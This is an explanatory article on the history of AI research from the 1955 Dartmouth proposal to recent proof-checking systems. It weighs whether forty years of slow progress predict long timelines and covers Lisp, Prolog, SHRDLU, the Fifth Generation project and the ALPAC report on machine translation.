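# Progress in AI research since the 1960s, and whether decades of slow progress predict when breakthroughs come

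## What does it mean to argue from forty years of slow progress?

John McCarthy's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) defines artificial intelligence (AI) as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". Research under that name began in the mid-1950s, and several of its founders expected machines with general intelligence within a generation. By 2000 nobody had built one. Some programs could play championship chess and others could take dictation, but none could turn from one task to another as a person does. Many people concluded that if some forty years of work, from about 1960 to about 2000, had brought so little, machines with the general abilities of people must be a very long way off, perhaps centuries. Whether this follows depends on what one means by "slow" and "human-level", and people have reached the conclusion by three different routes.

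### The summer at Dartmouth

On 31 August 1955, John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories proposed "a 2 month, 10 man study" of artificial intelligence (*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, 1955). They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The group planned to look for ways to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought ten well-chosen scientists could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a summer.

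They then listed the work involved under seven headings, from programming a computer to use language to the role of randomness in creative thought. Under the heading on computers, they conceded that existing machines might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

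Later writers have treated the Dartmouth proposal as a standard example of hubris. One remarked in the magazine Skeptic that the ten-person, two-month project was still going fifty years later, with tens of thousands of people working on it. This is a little unfair, since the four men behind the proposal had offered to make progress on part of the problem and had set no date for solving all of it. The forum post *In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype* describes knowing the proposal only for its "absurd optimism", then reading it in full and being impressed by how well its questions were chosen.

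The 1956 workshop was modest. McCarthy (1987) recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that the organisers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and received $7,500, which came through only in December, when most people had already made their summer plans. Some of those invited never came, and most of the others stayed briefly and at different times. The National Academy of Sciences (2024), in its memoir of McCarthy, calls the event a "rolling workshop". McCarthy remembered "no real joint work". The only results from running programs came from Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, whose program proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play checkers. McCarthy thought the workshop's main product was the idea of AI as a branch of science with its own name. He had hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI, and fifty years later he wrote in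 *The Dartmouth Workshop* that the breakthrough still needed new ideas.

### Symbolic AI and machine learning

The two programs at Dartmouth came from different approaches. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, and it reasons by manipulating them. The logic program stored formulas as strings of symbols and transformed them according to the rules of propositional logic. Newell and Simon compared its output with records of students doing the same exercise by rote. They later generalized the approach into the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, calls the hypothesis a founding principle of symbolic AI, which she says dominated the field until the 1990s and 2000s.

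In machine learning, the programmer fits a program's behaviour to data instead of writing it by hand. Samuel's checkers program adjusted for itself how much each feature of a position was worth, and it played well enough to beat a Connecticut champion. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, a simple ancestor of today's neural networks, is another example. Machine learning is as old as the rule-based approach, since the 1955 proposal had one heading for thought as the manipulation of words by rules and another for "neuron nets".

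Research during most of the slow decades focused on symbolic AI, while the advances since about 2010 have come, according to Mitchell, from deep neural networks trained on large amounts of data. Someone who argues from the record of 1960 to 2000 therefore needs to specify whether it is a record of AI as a whole or mainly of one approach that the field has since largely put aside.

### What counts as human-level

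Most people use "human-level AI" to mean, roughly, AI that does nearly all intellectual work as well as people do. The Dartmouth proposal set a looser standard, that a machine behave in ways people would call intelligent in a human. A good chess program already meets it. By 1973 McCarthy had a stricter standard in mind, machines capable of "any intellectual task humans can do".

McCarthy's *From Here to Human-Level AI* illustrates the difference between the two with an example. A physics examiner asks students to find the height of a building with a barometer, expecting them to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student might drop the barometer off the roof and time its fall, lower it on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. A person can mark all of these answers by using facts about roofs, string and janitors that nobody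 could have listed for her beforehand. Nearly all the AI programs of McCarthy's day worked only on problems where a human had already decided which facts were relevant, and he thought such programs could not reach human level however well they performed.

Present-day forecasters use definitions that differ at least as much, and their dates vary accordingly. The research group AI Impacts surveyed about 1,580 people who had published at leading venues in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Asked when machines could automate every occupation, they gave 2098. The two questions sound similar, but the answers are 56 years apart, and the surveyors say they do not know why the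 gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, sets a lower bar, AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives even odds by 2034. A claim that human-level AI is "centuries away" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies one of these targets or another.

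### Slow against promises, slow in absolute terms

People also confuse two senses of "slow". One is slow compared with predictions. Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. That gap reflects Simon's optimism as much as the pace of progress in chess programs, and someone with more cautious expectations could have found the same progress fast.

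Progress can also be slow in absolute terms, meaning that the field covered little of the distance it had to cover. The argument depends on this sense, which is much harder to establish because it requires some measure of the distance. One substitute is to compare AI with other sciences, as McCarthy did in a memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973). He wrote that progress in the theory of AI had been "disappointingly slow", but no worse than in genetics before the discovery of the structure of DNA, in embryology, or in the high-energy physics of the day. Progress in genetics had suddenly become fast, but McCarthy did not claim to know whether AI would go the same way. In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* (1998), he again granted that progress had been slow and called this unsurprising, "though there has been definite progress".

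The pace was also uneven. The field has had at least two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell sharply after disappointed expectations. Mitchell puts one in the 1970s, after official reviews in Britain and the United States had judged the field's prospects very poor, and another from the late 1980s. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Muehlhauser (2016) compared historians' accounts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and found that they disagree on the dates. Several date the first winter from about 1973. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their standard textbook, begin the "dose of reality" in 1966, when an official report found that machine translation had failed and the American government stopped funding it. Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field, remembered roughly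 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes". An average over the forty years therefore mixes periods of high and low funding and interest.

### The argument and its three forms

Stripped down, the argument runs:

1. Between about 1960 and about 2000, capable researchers tried to build human-level AI and got only a small part of the way.
2. The pace of those decades is a good guide to the pace of the decades that follow.
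3. Therefore human-level AI is a very long way off, probably centuries.

Some people, including AI researchers, have argued from slow past progress that fully intelligent machines are still far off. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) expected machines with the power of a human brain in the 2020s, but admitted that this might seem rash when half a century of work had barely brought computers level with insects. He reported that, for this reason, many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and offered "a few centuries as a more believable period". Moravec was describing his opponents and gave neither names nor numbers, so his report cannot show how common the opinion was.

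Premise 1 is a historical claim, and many people who reject the conclusion accept it. McCarthy accepted it, but he took the slow progress as a sign that nobody could name a date. Muehlhauser traced McCarthy's best-known estimate to a 1977 quip that human-level AI would take between five and 500 years. Most of the dispute is over premise 2, where the argument divides into three versions that rest on different evidence, and one can fail without the others failing.

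To argue from rate is to estimate how much of the distance to human-level AI the field has covered and how long that took, then assume it will cover the rest at the same speed. In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson guessed that AI had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level abilities in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. At that speed the remaining 90 to 95% would take between 180 and 380 years, which is one way to arrive at "a few centuries". The projection works only if the distance can be measured and the speed stays constant. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent critic of AI, denied that there was any such distance. Mitchell quotes the comparison he borrowed from his brother Stuart, that calling each new program a step towards human-level AI was like crediting the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards the moon. Dreyfus was arguing against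 optimists, but his objection applies equally to a pessimist who says that the field is 5% of the way there.

The argument from elapsed years treats each year as one attempt. Every attempt so far has failed, and a long unbroken run of failures is a reason to think the next will fail too. The argument requires no estimate of how far away human-level AI is, and a person who knows nothing about computers can use it. That is its attraction and also the usual complaint against it, since it counts a year of heavy investment the same as a year in an AI winter. Its conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. If the chance of success stays at only 2% a year, the odds that success has come reach one half after about 35 years, so a small chance next year is compatible with human-level AI within a working lifetime. Alexander uses some of this reasoning in his own forecast. Part of the probability he leaves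 for dates after 2045 comes from what he calls the "Nothing Ever Happens" heuristic, though he describes his use of it as naive.

The argument from failed promises is more about forecasters than about machines. It holds that because researchers were wrong when they said success was near, we should discount people who say so now. Muehlhauser undertook his study because he kept encountering this view. The argument is compatible with rapid progress, since a field can move quickly but still more slowly than people expected. Taken strictly, it also gives no date for success. Discounting a twenty-year forecast only returns us to what we would have believed without it, and we would need a further argument, perhaps one of the other two, to conclude that success is centuries away.

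### Whether years are the right thing to count

The main reply is that calendar years may be the wrong thing to count. Moravec argued that AI research had not progressed steadily for fifty years but had "marked time for thirty of them", when the computers available to its programs hardly improved. If progress depends on some input, such as computing power, data or the number of people working on AI, then forty years with little of that input are weak evidence about ten years with a great deal of it.

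The reply most directly challenges the argument from rate, because a speed per year means little if progress depends on something other than time. It also casts doubt on the argument from elapsed years, because it leaves unclear what should count as one attempt. It barely affects the argument from failed promises. Researchers who overestimated what existing machines could do were still wrong, and those who now expect success from larger machines are also making a promise.

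Moravec's choice of computing power as the input is also open to dispute. The Dartmouth proposers had said explicitly that machine capacity was not the main obstacle, and McCarthy never came to think it was. In 1973 he blamed the slow pace mainly on wrong ideas about method, which had kept people from working on the right problems. In 1977 he said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. If he was right, counting computing power instead of years would not help much, because nobody knows when the necessary ideas will come.

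## What did Lisp and Prolog do for AI research?

If the Dartmouth proposers were right that the main obstacle to AI was writing programs, better programming languages should have sped the field up. McCarthy began designing Lisp in 1958 and published it in 1960, and Alain Colmerauer, Philippe Roussel and Robert Kowalski worked out Prolog in the early 1970s. Both languages did most of what their designers wanted, so they are a fair test of the proposers' claim.

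### Lisp: computing with lists

McCarthy wanted Lisp for his Advice Taker, a program he proposed in 1958 that would store facts about the world as sentences in a formal language and decide what to do by drawing conclusions from them. IBM's Fortran, the main language for scientific work, suited arithmetic but had no convenient way to take a sentence apart. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described a list-processing language, IPL, at Dartmouth, but McCarthy recalled in *History of Lisp* (1979) that he had "little temptation" to copy it because its form was based on the loading program of one particular computer.

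Lisp data consist of atoms, which are symbols such as X or PLUS, and lists, which hold atoms and other lists between parentheses. The sum x + 3y + z is written (PLUS X (TIMES 3 Y) Z). The operator comes first, so a program can identify the type of expression from the first item. Programs process lists mainly with `car`, which returns the first item, `cdr`, which returns the rest, and `cons`, which puts a new item on the front. In memory, each item in a list takes up one machine word. Half of the word holds the item's location and the other half holds the location of the next word, so a list can grow without the programmer fixing its length in advance.

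The language also needed a way to choose between cases. While writing chess routines in Fortran in 1957–58, McCarthy invented the conditional expression, which runs tests in order and evaluates only the branch it needs. This makes it practical to define a function recursively, or in terms of itself. The factorial of n, for example, is 1 if n is 0, and otherwise n times the factorial of n − 1. McCarthy's *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I* works through 2!, which the machine replaces with 2 × 1! and then with 2 × 1 × 0!. The expansion stops there because the machine doesn't evaluate the second branch when n is 0.

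His test problem in the summer of 1958 was the differentiation of algebraic expressions. The textbook rules go almost directly into recursive form:

```
diff(e, X) =
  ONE                              if e is the atom X
  ZERO                             if e is any other atom
  (PLUS diff(a, X) diff(b, X))     if e is (PLUS a b)
  (PLUS (TIMES diff(a, X) b)
        (TIMES a diff(b, X)))      if e is (TIMES a b)
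```

To differentiate xy + a, the program starts with (PLUS (TIMES X Y) A). The first item is PLUS, so it calls itself on the two parts separately. The second part, A, is an atom other than X and gives ZERO. The first part begins with TIMES, so the last rule applies and gives (PLUS (TIMES ONE Y) (TIMES X ZERO)). The full answer is (PLUS (PLUS (TIMES ONE Y) (TIMES X ZERO)) ZERO), which is a clumsy way of writing y. A second recursive program can tidy it up, and neither program does any arithmetic.

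Other people had already written differentiation programs, and McCarthy used the problem only to find out which operations a symbolic language needs. He could not run his own program that summer because IBM's list-processing extension of Fortran had neither conditional expressions nor recursion. As he remembered it, the IBM group argued that nobody needed them. That autumn he and Minsky started an AI project at MIT, for which they asked for a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch.

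### Eval and garbage collection

A Lisp function is itself a list. The function that squares a number is (LAMBDA (X) (TIMES X X)), and a program can build it, take it apart or alter it with the same three operations it uses on data. In a theoretical paper, McCarthy wanted to show that Lisp described computation more neatly than the Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, so he wrote a Lisp function, `eval`, that works out the value of any Lisp expression. It takes the expression and a table of what each variable stands for. If the expression is an atom, `eval` looks it up in the table. If it is a list beginning with COND, which marks a conditional, `eval` tries the tests in order. If it begins with a function's name, `eval` evaluates the arguments by calling itself and then applies the function to the results.

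McCarthy meant this as mathematics. Steve Russell, who was working on the project, noticed that `eval` would serve as an interpreter, a program that runs other programs directly. He translated it into machine code by hand, which made Lisp usable. Programmers kept using the paper's parenthesized notation because the more readable notation McCarthy had planned for everyday use "receded into the indefinite future".

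The differentiation program also left behind many intermediate lists that it no longer needed. In IPL, the programmer had to write explicit instructions to erase such lists, but McCarthy thought that this would spoil a clean definition. His solution, garbage collection, lets the unused lists pile up until free memory runs out. The system then follows every link from the program's variables, marks each word it can reach, and frees the rest. This took several seconds on the IBM 704. Garbage collection also ruined the first public demonstration of Lisp, for visitors from industry, when memory ran out halfway through and the terminal began to type a full page of statistics about the garbage collector at ten characters a second.

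By the early 1960s people at MIT had used Lisp to integrate formulas, calculate the properties of electrical networks and check mathematical proofs. But McCarthy said early versions were 10 to 100 times slower than Fortran with numbers.

### Prolog: stating the problem and leaving the search to the machine

Prolog was a by-product of Colmerauer's attempt, begun in 1970, to make a computer reason and converse in French. He had previously led a machine-translation project in Montreal. *The birth of Prolog* (Colmerauer and Roussel, 1992) describes how their small group in Marseille first joined a French grammar to a separate theorem prover. Kowalski, a specialist in automated proof from Edinburgh, visited in 1971 and 1972 and helped them see that a proof procedure could also run programs. According to Kowalski's *The Early Years of Logic Programming*, the name came from Roussel's wife, Jacqueline,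 and is short for *programmation en logique*.

A Prolog program consists of facts and rules. Each rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions, a form that logicians call a Horn clause. The program below adapts a text that the Marseille group gave their system in 1972. In it, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and capitalized words are variables.

```
person(X) :- psychiatrist(X).
sick(Y)   :- psychiatrist(X), person(Y), analyses(X, Y).
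psychiatrist(jacques).
psychiatrist(marie).
analyses(marie, jacques).
```

Prolog runs it using unification, resolution and backtracking. Unification looks for values of the variables that make two expressions identical. For example, `analyses(X, jacques)` unifies with the last fact if X is marie, but `analyses(jacques, jacques)` cannot unify with it. Resolution is a rule for proving theorems that Alan Robinson introduced in 1965. Prolog uses a simple form of it, finding a rule whose conclusion unifies with the current goal and replacing the goal with that rule's conditions. When a goal fails, Prolog backtracks to its most recent choice, undoes every value assigned since then and tries the next option.

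Suppose the user asks whether Jacques is sick, `sick(jacques)`.

1. The goal unifies with the conclusion of the second rule, with Y as jacques. Three goals replace it: `psychiatrist(X)`, `person(jacques)` and `analyses(X, jacques)`.
2. Prolog takes the first goal and tries the facts from the top. X becomes jacques.
3. It proves `person(jacques)` from the first rule, because Jacques is a psychiatrist.
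4. The third goal is now `analyses(jacques, jacques)`. No fact matches, so the goal fails.
5. Prolog goes back to step 2, drops the value of X and takes the next fact. X becomes marie.
6. It proves `person(jacques)` a second time, finds `analyses(marie, jacques)` among the facts and answers yes.

The programmer never wrote any instructions for carrying out this search. The website Prolog Heritage quotes Colmerauer comparing the change from an ordinary language to a schoolboy's move from arithmetic to algebra. In Prolog, he said, the programmer names the unknowns and states how they are related, and the computer goes through the possible cases. The same rules can also run in more than one direction. Given only the joined list [1, 2], the two lines of Prolog that join one list to another produce all three ways of splitting it, whereas a Lisp function for joining lists only works forwards.

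Two features of the example caused trouble later. First, if the fact about Marie is missing, Prolog returns no, because it treats whatever it cannot prove as false. That is reasonable for a railway timetable but not for a diagnosis. The 1972 system, which had no such fact, returned "I don't know". Second, Prolog repeats work. It proved `person(jacques)` twice, and with a thousand psychiatrists it might do so a thousand times. Moving `analyses(X, Y)` to the front of the rule avoids this, although the order of the conditions makes no difference in logic. This is one reason Kowalski warned that claims about logic programming in general do not always hold for Prolog.

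### What SHRDLU could do

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote as a doctoral student at MIT between 1968 and 1970, is the best-known program from these years. It conversed in typed English about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, which it could move with a simulated arm. Winograd wrote it in Lisp and Micro-Planner, a language that he, Gerald Sussman and Eugene Charniak had built on top of Lisp from Carl Hewitt's design for a larger language, Planner. As in Prolog, the programmer stated goals and ways to achieve them, and the system backtracked when one way failed.

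SHRDLU turned the meaning of a phrase into a small program. For "a red cube which supports a pyramid", it built a Micro-Planner routine that looked for a red block with equal sides, then for a pyramid, and then checked that the block was holding up the pyramid. A Lisp program could assemble such a routine and run it immediately, because Lisp programs are themselves lists. Commands worked similarly. To put one block on another, SHRDLU's first goal was to clear the top of the second block, which might require finding space for whatever stood there. It kept a record of these goals, so when a user asked why it had moved something, it could answer with the goal one level up. It worked out from context what "it" referred to, and asked which pyramid the user meant when there were several. A user could also define a "steeple" as a certain kind of stack and then tell SHRDLU to build one.

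A single student produced all of this in about two years, which is strong evidence that the languages helped. Colmerauer and his colleagues heard Winograd lecture in September 1971 and were puzzled that he had not used a unified formalism. In the autumn of 1972 they completed a conversational system written entirely in Prolog, with 610 clauses. By Colmerauer and Roussel's account, it had built-in rules for pronouns, articles, prepositions and French word endings, and it could reason about any nouns and verbs the user typed. But it had no table or blocks, and no information about what the nouns meant.

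Neither system led to a program that could talk about the world in general. Everything SHRDLU could say depended on procedures that Winograd had written for blocks, and another subject would have needed different procedures. Whether enough hand-written knowledge would have solved this is disputed. Winograd did not extend the program to wider subjects, and by the 1980s he was arguing in print against the assumptions behind it. The blocks world was also too small to reveal a second problem, which is how quickly the number of possible move sequences grows. Suppose that each move takes one uncovered cube and puts it on another cube or back on the table. Ten cubes standing separately then allow 90 first moves and roughly 880 million sequences of five moves. SHRDLU did not search through them, because Winograd had specified which subgoal to try first.

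### Why better notation did not stop the combinatorial explosion

Combinatorial explosion is the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a search must examine as a problem gets larger. If each step has b choices and a solution takes d steps, there are b to the power d lines of reasoning to try. Prolog makes such a search easy to write but does not reduce the number of lines of reasoning.

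The Marseille group ran into this with only four rules of general logic. One rule in their 1971 system stated that every set is a subset of itself, and another that if x is a subset of y, and y of z, then x is a subset of z. To show that cats are a subset of animals, the system could use the second rule to look for a y in between, and then use the first to choose cats itself as y. It would then have to show that cats are a subset of animals, which is where it started. Colmerauer and Roussel call the untimely inferences from these two rules the system's main problem.

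Their paper also reports that David Warren, who used an early Prolog in Marseille in 1974, measured its speed at about 200 unifications a second. The table takes a modest b of 3 and compares that speed with a billion steps a second, the top of the range that the planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed for in the early 1980s. It counts one step for each line of reasoning, which overstates what both machines could do.

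| Steps to the solution (d) | Lines of reasoning (3 to the power d) | At 200 a second | At 1 billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 5 minutes | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 202 days | 3.5 seconds |
| 30 | 206 trillion | 33,000 years | 2.4 days |
| 40 | 12 quintillion | 1.9 billion years | 385 years |

The faster machine is five million times as fast, but it gets only 14 steps further in the same running time. In general, a machine that is r times as fast gets log_b(r) steps further, or about two steps for each tenfold increase in speed when b is 3. The same formula applies to speedups from a faster interpreter or a better compiler.

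Lowering b, the number of choices per step, does far more. With two choices per step instead of three, the 20-step problem takes the 1974 machine 87 minutes instead of 202 days. But somebody has to know which choices are hopeless, and the language cannot supply that knowledge. Since 1973, Prolog has had an operator, the cut, that makes the system discard the options it has not yet tried, but the programmer must decide where to put it. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) still lists among the language's weaknesses how easily beginners write programs that loop forever or use huge resources.

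### Lisp machines

Most American AI laboratories in the 1970s used the PDP-10, a computer whose makers had designed some of its instructions with Lisp in mind. Its 18-bit addresses let a program directly reach only 262,144 words of memory, and by the middle of the decade researchers expected their growing programs to need more.

In 1973 Peter Deutsch proposed a single-user computer that would run Lisp and little else, and in 1974 Richard Greenblatt started a project at MIT to build one for less than $70,000. Before adding two Lisp values, an ordinary computer had to run extra instructions to check that both were numbers. A Lisp machine stored a tag with each value to record its type, and its circuits checked the tags while they did the addition. The circuits also sped up function calls and garbage collection. The MIT group then quarreled and split into two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp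 Machines Incorporated, and Xerox and Texas Instruments also sold Lisp machines.

The market for Lisp machines was never large, with one estimate putting the total at about 7,000 machines by 1988. By then general-purpose workstations ran Lisp well enough that customers had little reason to pay extra for special hardware. The companies that made Lisp machines ran into difficulty around the time of the second AI winter, as did many firms that sold expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). Developers of expert systems had been among the Lisp machine companies' customers.

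### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The investment in Prolog was larger and came from a government. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project to strengthen the country's computer industry. Its planners wanted large parallel computers, with many processors working at once, to run AI programs written in a logic language. They aimed for between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second, where an inference is roughly one application of a rule. They also talked of machines that would converse in ordinary language and reason over large stores of knowledge. The government spent somewhat more than 50 billion yen, several hundred million dollars, over about a decade. The scale of the plan alarmed Britain and the United States, which responded by starting programmes of their own.

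The project's research centre, ICOT, first built personal computers that ran Prolog, much as Lisp machines ran Lisp. It then had to combine logic programming with parallel hardware, and changed languages to do so. In Prolog, one condition of a rule often has to wait for values that another condition produces, and backtracking may later withdraw those values. If many processors are working on the conditions at the same time, each withdrawal has to reach all the others. During a visit to ICOT, Ehud Shapiro designed a simpler language that left out backtracking to avoid this complication, as Körner and colleagues explain. The language ICOT later used to program its parallel machines also had no backtracking. Once a program in such a language has picked a rule, it cannot go back and try another, so programmers again had to write any search themselves.

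The engineers did build parallel machines, the largest with several hundred processors, and software to run on them, but industry did not adopt them. Ordinary microprocessors had improved quickly, and by the time the project ended in the early 1990s few customers wanted a computer designed for logic. The project also did not produce the conversing, reasoning machines its planners had described. It is a poor test of whether logic could have led to human-level AI, since a good part of the money went into hardware. But it does show that several hundred million dollars and a large gain in speed did not turn an elegant language into a general reasoner, and the arithmetic of the search gave little reason to expect that they would.

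### Did the tools speed up the field?

Lisp and Prolog made individual researchers faster. Winograd worked largely alone, and the Marseille group finished its first large Prolog program within a year of winning a grant of about $20,000. A Fortran programmer would have had to write the list handling, recursion and search before starting to process English or French. Execution speed mattered too, and in the 1970s Warren overcame much of the objection that Prolog was slow with a compiler whose output, according to Körner and colleagues, rivalled Lisp systems.

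It is much harder to show that Lisp and Prolog sped up the field as a whole, because we can't compare the 1960s with a version that lacked Lisp. The history of the Advice Taker suggests that the gain was limited. McCarthy designed Lisp so that he could write this program, which was meant to have common sense, and the language was working by 1962. More than thirty years later, he used the example of the examiner and the barometer to show that programs still lacked that ability. Lisp gave researchers a way to express facts and operate on them, but it didn't help with deciding which facts to include or which conclusions were worth drawing.

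Researchers had good programming languages almost from the start, so a defender of the field cannot blame the slow decades on bad ones. Lisp and Prolog also count against the Dartmouth proposers' diagnosis, "inability to write programs", if the phrase means a lack of notation, but not if it means that nobody knew what the programs should do.

There is little evidence that Lisp and Prolog held AI back by tying it to symbolic methods. Early Lisp was slow at arithmetic, which makes up most of machine learning, and this may have discouraged some researchers from combining the two approaches. But it did not prevent anyone from pursuing machine learning. Samuel's checkers program and Rosenblatt's perceptron did not depend on Lisp, and anyone who wanted to fit a program to data could use Fortran.

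### What spread into ordinary programming

Both languages had a larger effect on programming in general than on the goal they were designed for. By the early 1960s, Lisp had garbage collection, an interactive interpreter, conditional expressions and functions that take other functions as arguments. Researchers write most of today's machine-learning programs in Python, which has all four features, and garbage collection is also standard in Java and JavaScript. Lisp machines were among the first commercial computers with windows, a mouse and high-resolution graphics.

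Prolog left fewer visible traces. Engineers at Ericsson used it to write the first interpreter for Erlang, a language for telephone systems that WhatsApp and other companies still use. Some designers of the Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs, had earlier worked on Prolog at a company called Quintus. Körner and colleagues point out that the type-checking rules in Java's official specification are written in Prolog.

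### Symbolic tools since 2011

When IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, it used Prolog to analyse the language of the clues, along with many statistical methods. Prolog is still used to analyse and verify programs, where the rules are exact and a wrong answer can have serious consequences. The most notable recent work pairs a symbolic tool with a learned model.

Proof checkers are the clearest case. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a programming language for writing proofs so exactly that a small program can check every step. Finding a 20-step proof with three options at each step may mean trying 3.5 billion lines of reasoning, as in the table above, but checking a finished one takes 20 steps. A learned model can help find the proof. If, for illustration, a model picks a correct next step 80% of the time, it will get all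 20 right in about one attempt in 87, which takes fewer than 2,000 steps on average. Lean rejects the faulty attempts, so they do no harm.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works roughly on this principle. It learned by trying to prove millions of statements in Lean and was rewarded for each proof that passed the check. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the hardest took the system up to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six. In 2025, systems from Harmonic, an American start-up, and the Chinese company ByteDance produced Lean proofs for five of that year's six problems.

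That same summer, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also solved five of the six problems, writing in ordinary English and without a proof checker. The ability to solve such problems therefore does not depend on Lean, but Lean adds certainty that a proof is correct. Human graders had to read the English proofs, while anyone can check a Lean proof by running a program, provided that the Lean statement matches the contest problem.

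Pairing language models with Prolog divides the work in the same way. The model reads a question in English and writes facts and rules, and a Prolog interpreter derives the answer. By 2025 some researchers were training the model with the interpreter's result as the reward. In the 1972 Marseille system, over 400 of the 610 clauses dealt with French grammar and word endings, and 162 with deduction. A language model now handles the language without a hand-written grammar, and Prolog does the deduction much as it did then. The weak point is the translation from English into Prolog. The 1972 text included the sentence "Every person he analyzes is sick". If the model takes "he" to be the wrong man, the interpreter will correctly apply a mistaken rule, and its output won't show that the answer is wrong.

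## How much did AI progress between 1960 and 2000?

The claim that AI progressed slowly between 1960 and 2000 covers many fields, which progressed at different rates. The table compares what programs could do in eight of them at the start and end of the period.

| Field | Around 1965 | Around 2000 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Rough English versions of Russian papers, slow to read and sometimes wrong | Free web translation that gives the gist; near-finished output for narrow texts such as weather bulletins | Reliable translation of ordinary text without a human editor |
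| Speech recognition | The ten digits and a few other words | Dictation software with vocabularies of tens of thousands of words | Casual conversation; any grasp of what the speaker meant |
| Character reading | Print in a few typefaces | Most printed text; handwritten addresses on mail | Unrestricted handwriting |
| Theorem proving | Textbook theorems of elementary logic | Proof of a conjecture open for 60 years; checks on chip designs | Choosing what to prove; long proofs without human steering |
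| Constraint solving | Puzzles and simple drawings | Factory schedules, timetables, telescope bookings | Turning a real problem into constraints |
| Expert systems | The first project, just begun | Rule-based programs inside ordinary business software | Learning from experience; common sense |
| Computer vision | Plain blocks in a clear photograph | Road following, factory inspection | Naming everyday objects in ordinary photographs |
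| Robots | Factory arms repeating fixed motions | Hundreds of thousands of factory arms; a rover on Mars | Handling unfamiliar objects in an ordinary home |

Two official reviews, one American and one British, did much to give the early decades their reputation for failure.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that used a 250-word vocabulary to translate selected Russian sentences into readable English. American agencies wanted to read Soviet science and paid for machine translation research over the next ten years. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation on this research. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories chaired it. Two members had worked on machine translation and,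 according to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), had become disillusioned with it.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) examined whether the government needed more translation and found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and gave work to about 300 of them in an average month. The report also described a test in which people read the same Russian documents in human and machine translation. In physics, readers of the raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editing cut the loss of comprehension in physics to 13%, but it made almost no difference in the earth sciences (25% before editing and 23% after). With editing, the Air Force's machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, more than the $33 that contract translators charged.

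The committee printed four programs' translations of one Russian article on space biology. One translated guinea pigs, whose Russian name means "sea piglets", as "the maritime piglets". Another translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words for cell and tissue also mean cage and fabric. A third listed several meanings and left the reader to choose, so an onion became "onion/bow". A human translator hardly notices such choices, because she knows that the article is about biology. Victor Yngve, who ran the project at MIT, said the field had met "a semantic barrier" and would need machines that understood what they were translating.

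ALPAC concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing and that "none is in immediate prospect". It recommended spending on aids for human translators. Pierce separately asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year for basic research on computers and language, because he and others feared that the report would end funding for that research too.

Hutchins writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for some twenty years and made an interest in it "almost shameful". Nelson (1967), writing in Science, listed only a few surviving projects and compared the field's prospects to "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". But Hutchins also thinks people exaggerate the report's effect. Several projects had lost their money before it appeared, and two others, at Wayne State University and the University of Texas,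 continued into the 1970s. He faults the committee for comparing general-purpose systems, two of them still experimental, with the hand-picked sentences of 1954. He also doubts its best-known figure, $20 million spent over ten years, and puts the cost of American research nearer $12 or $13 million. The larger sum included computer equipment, work abroad and $59,000 for ALPAC itself.

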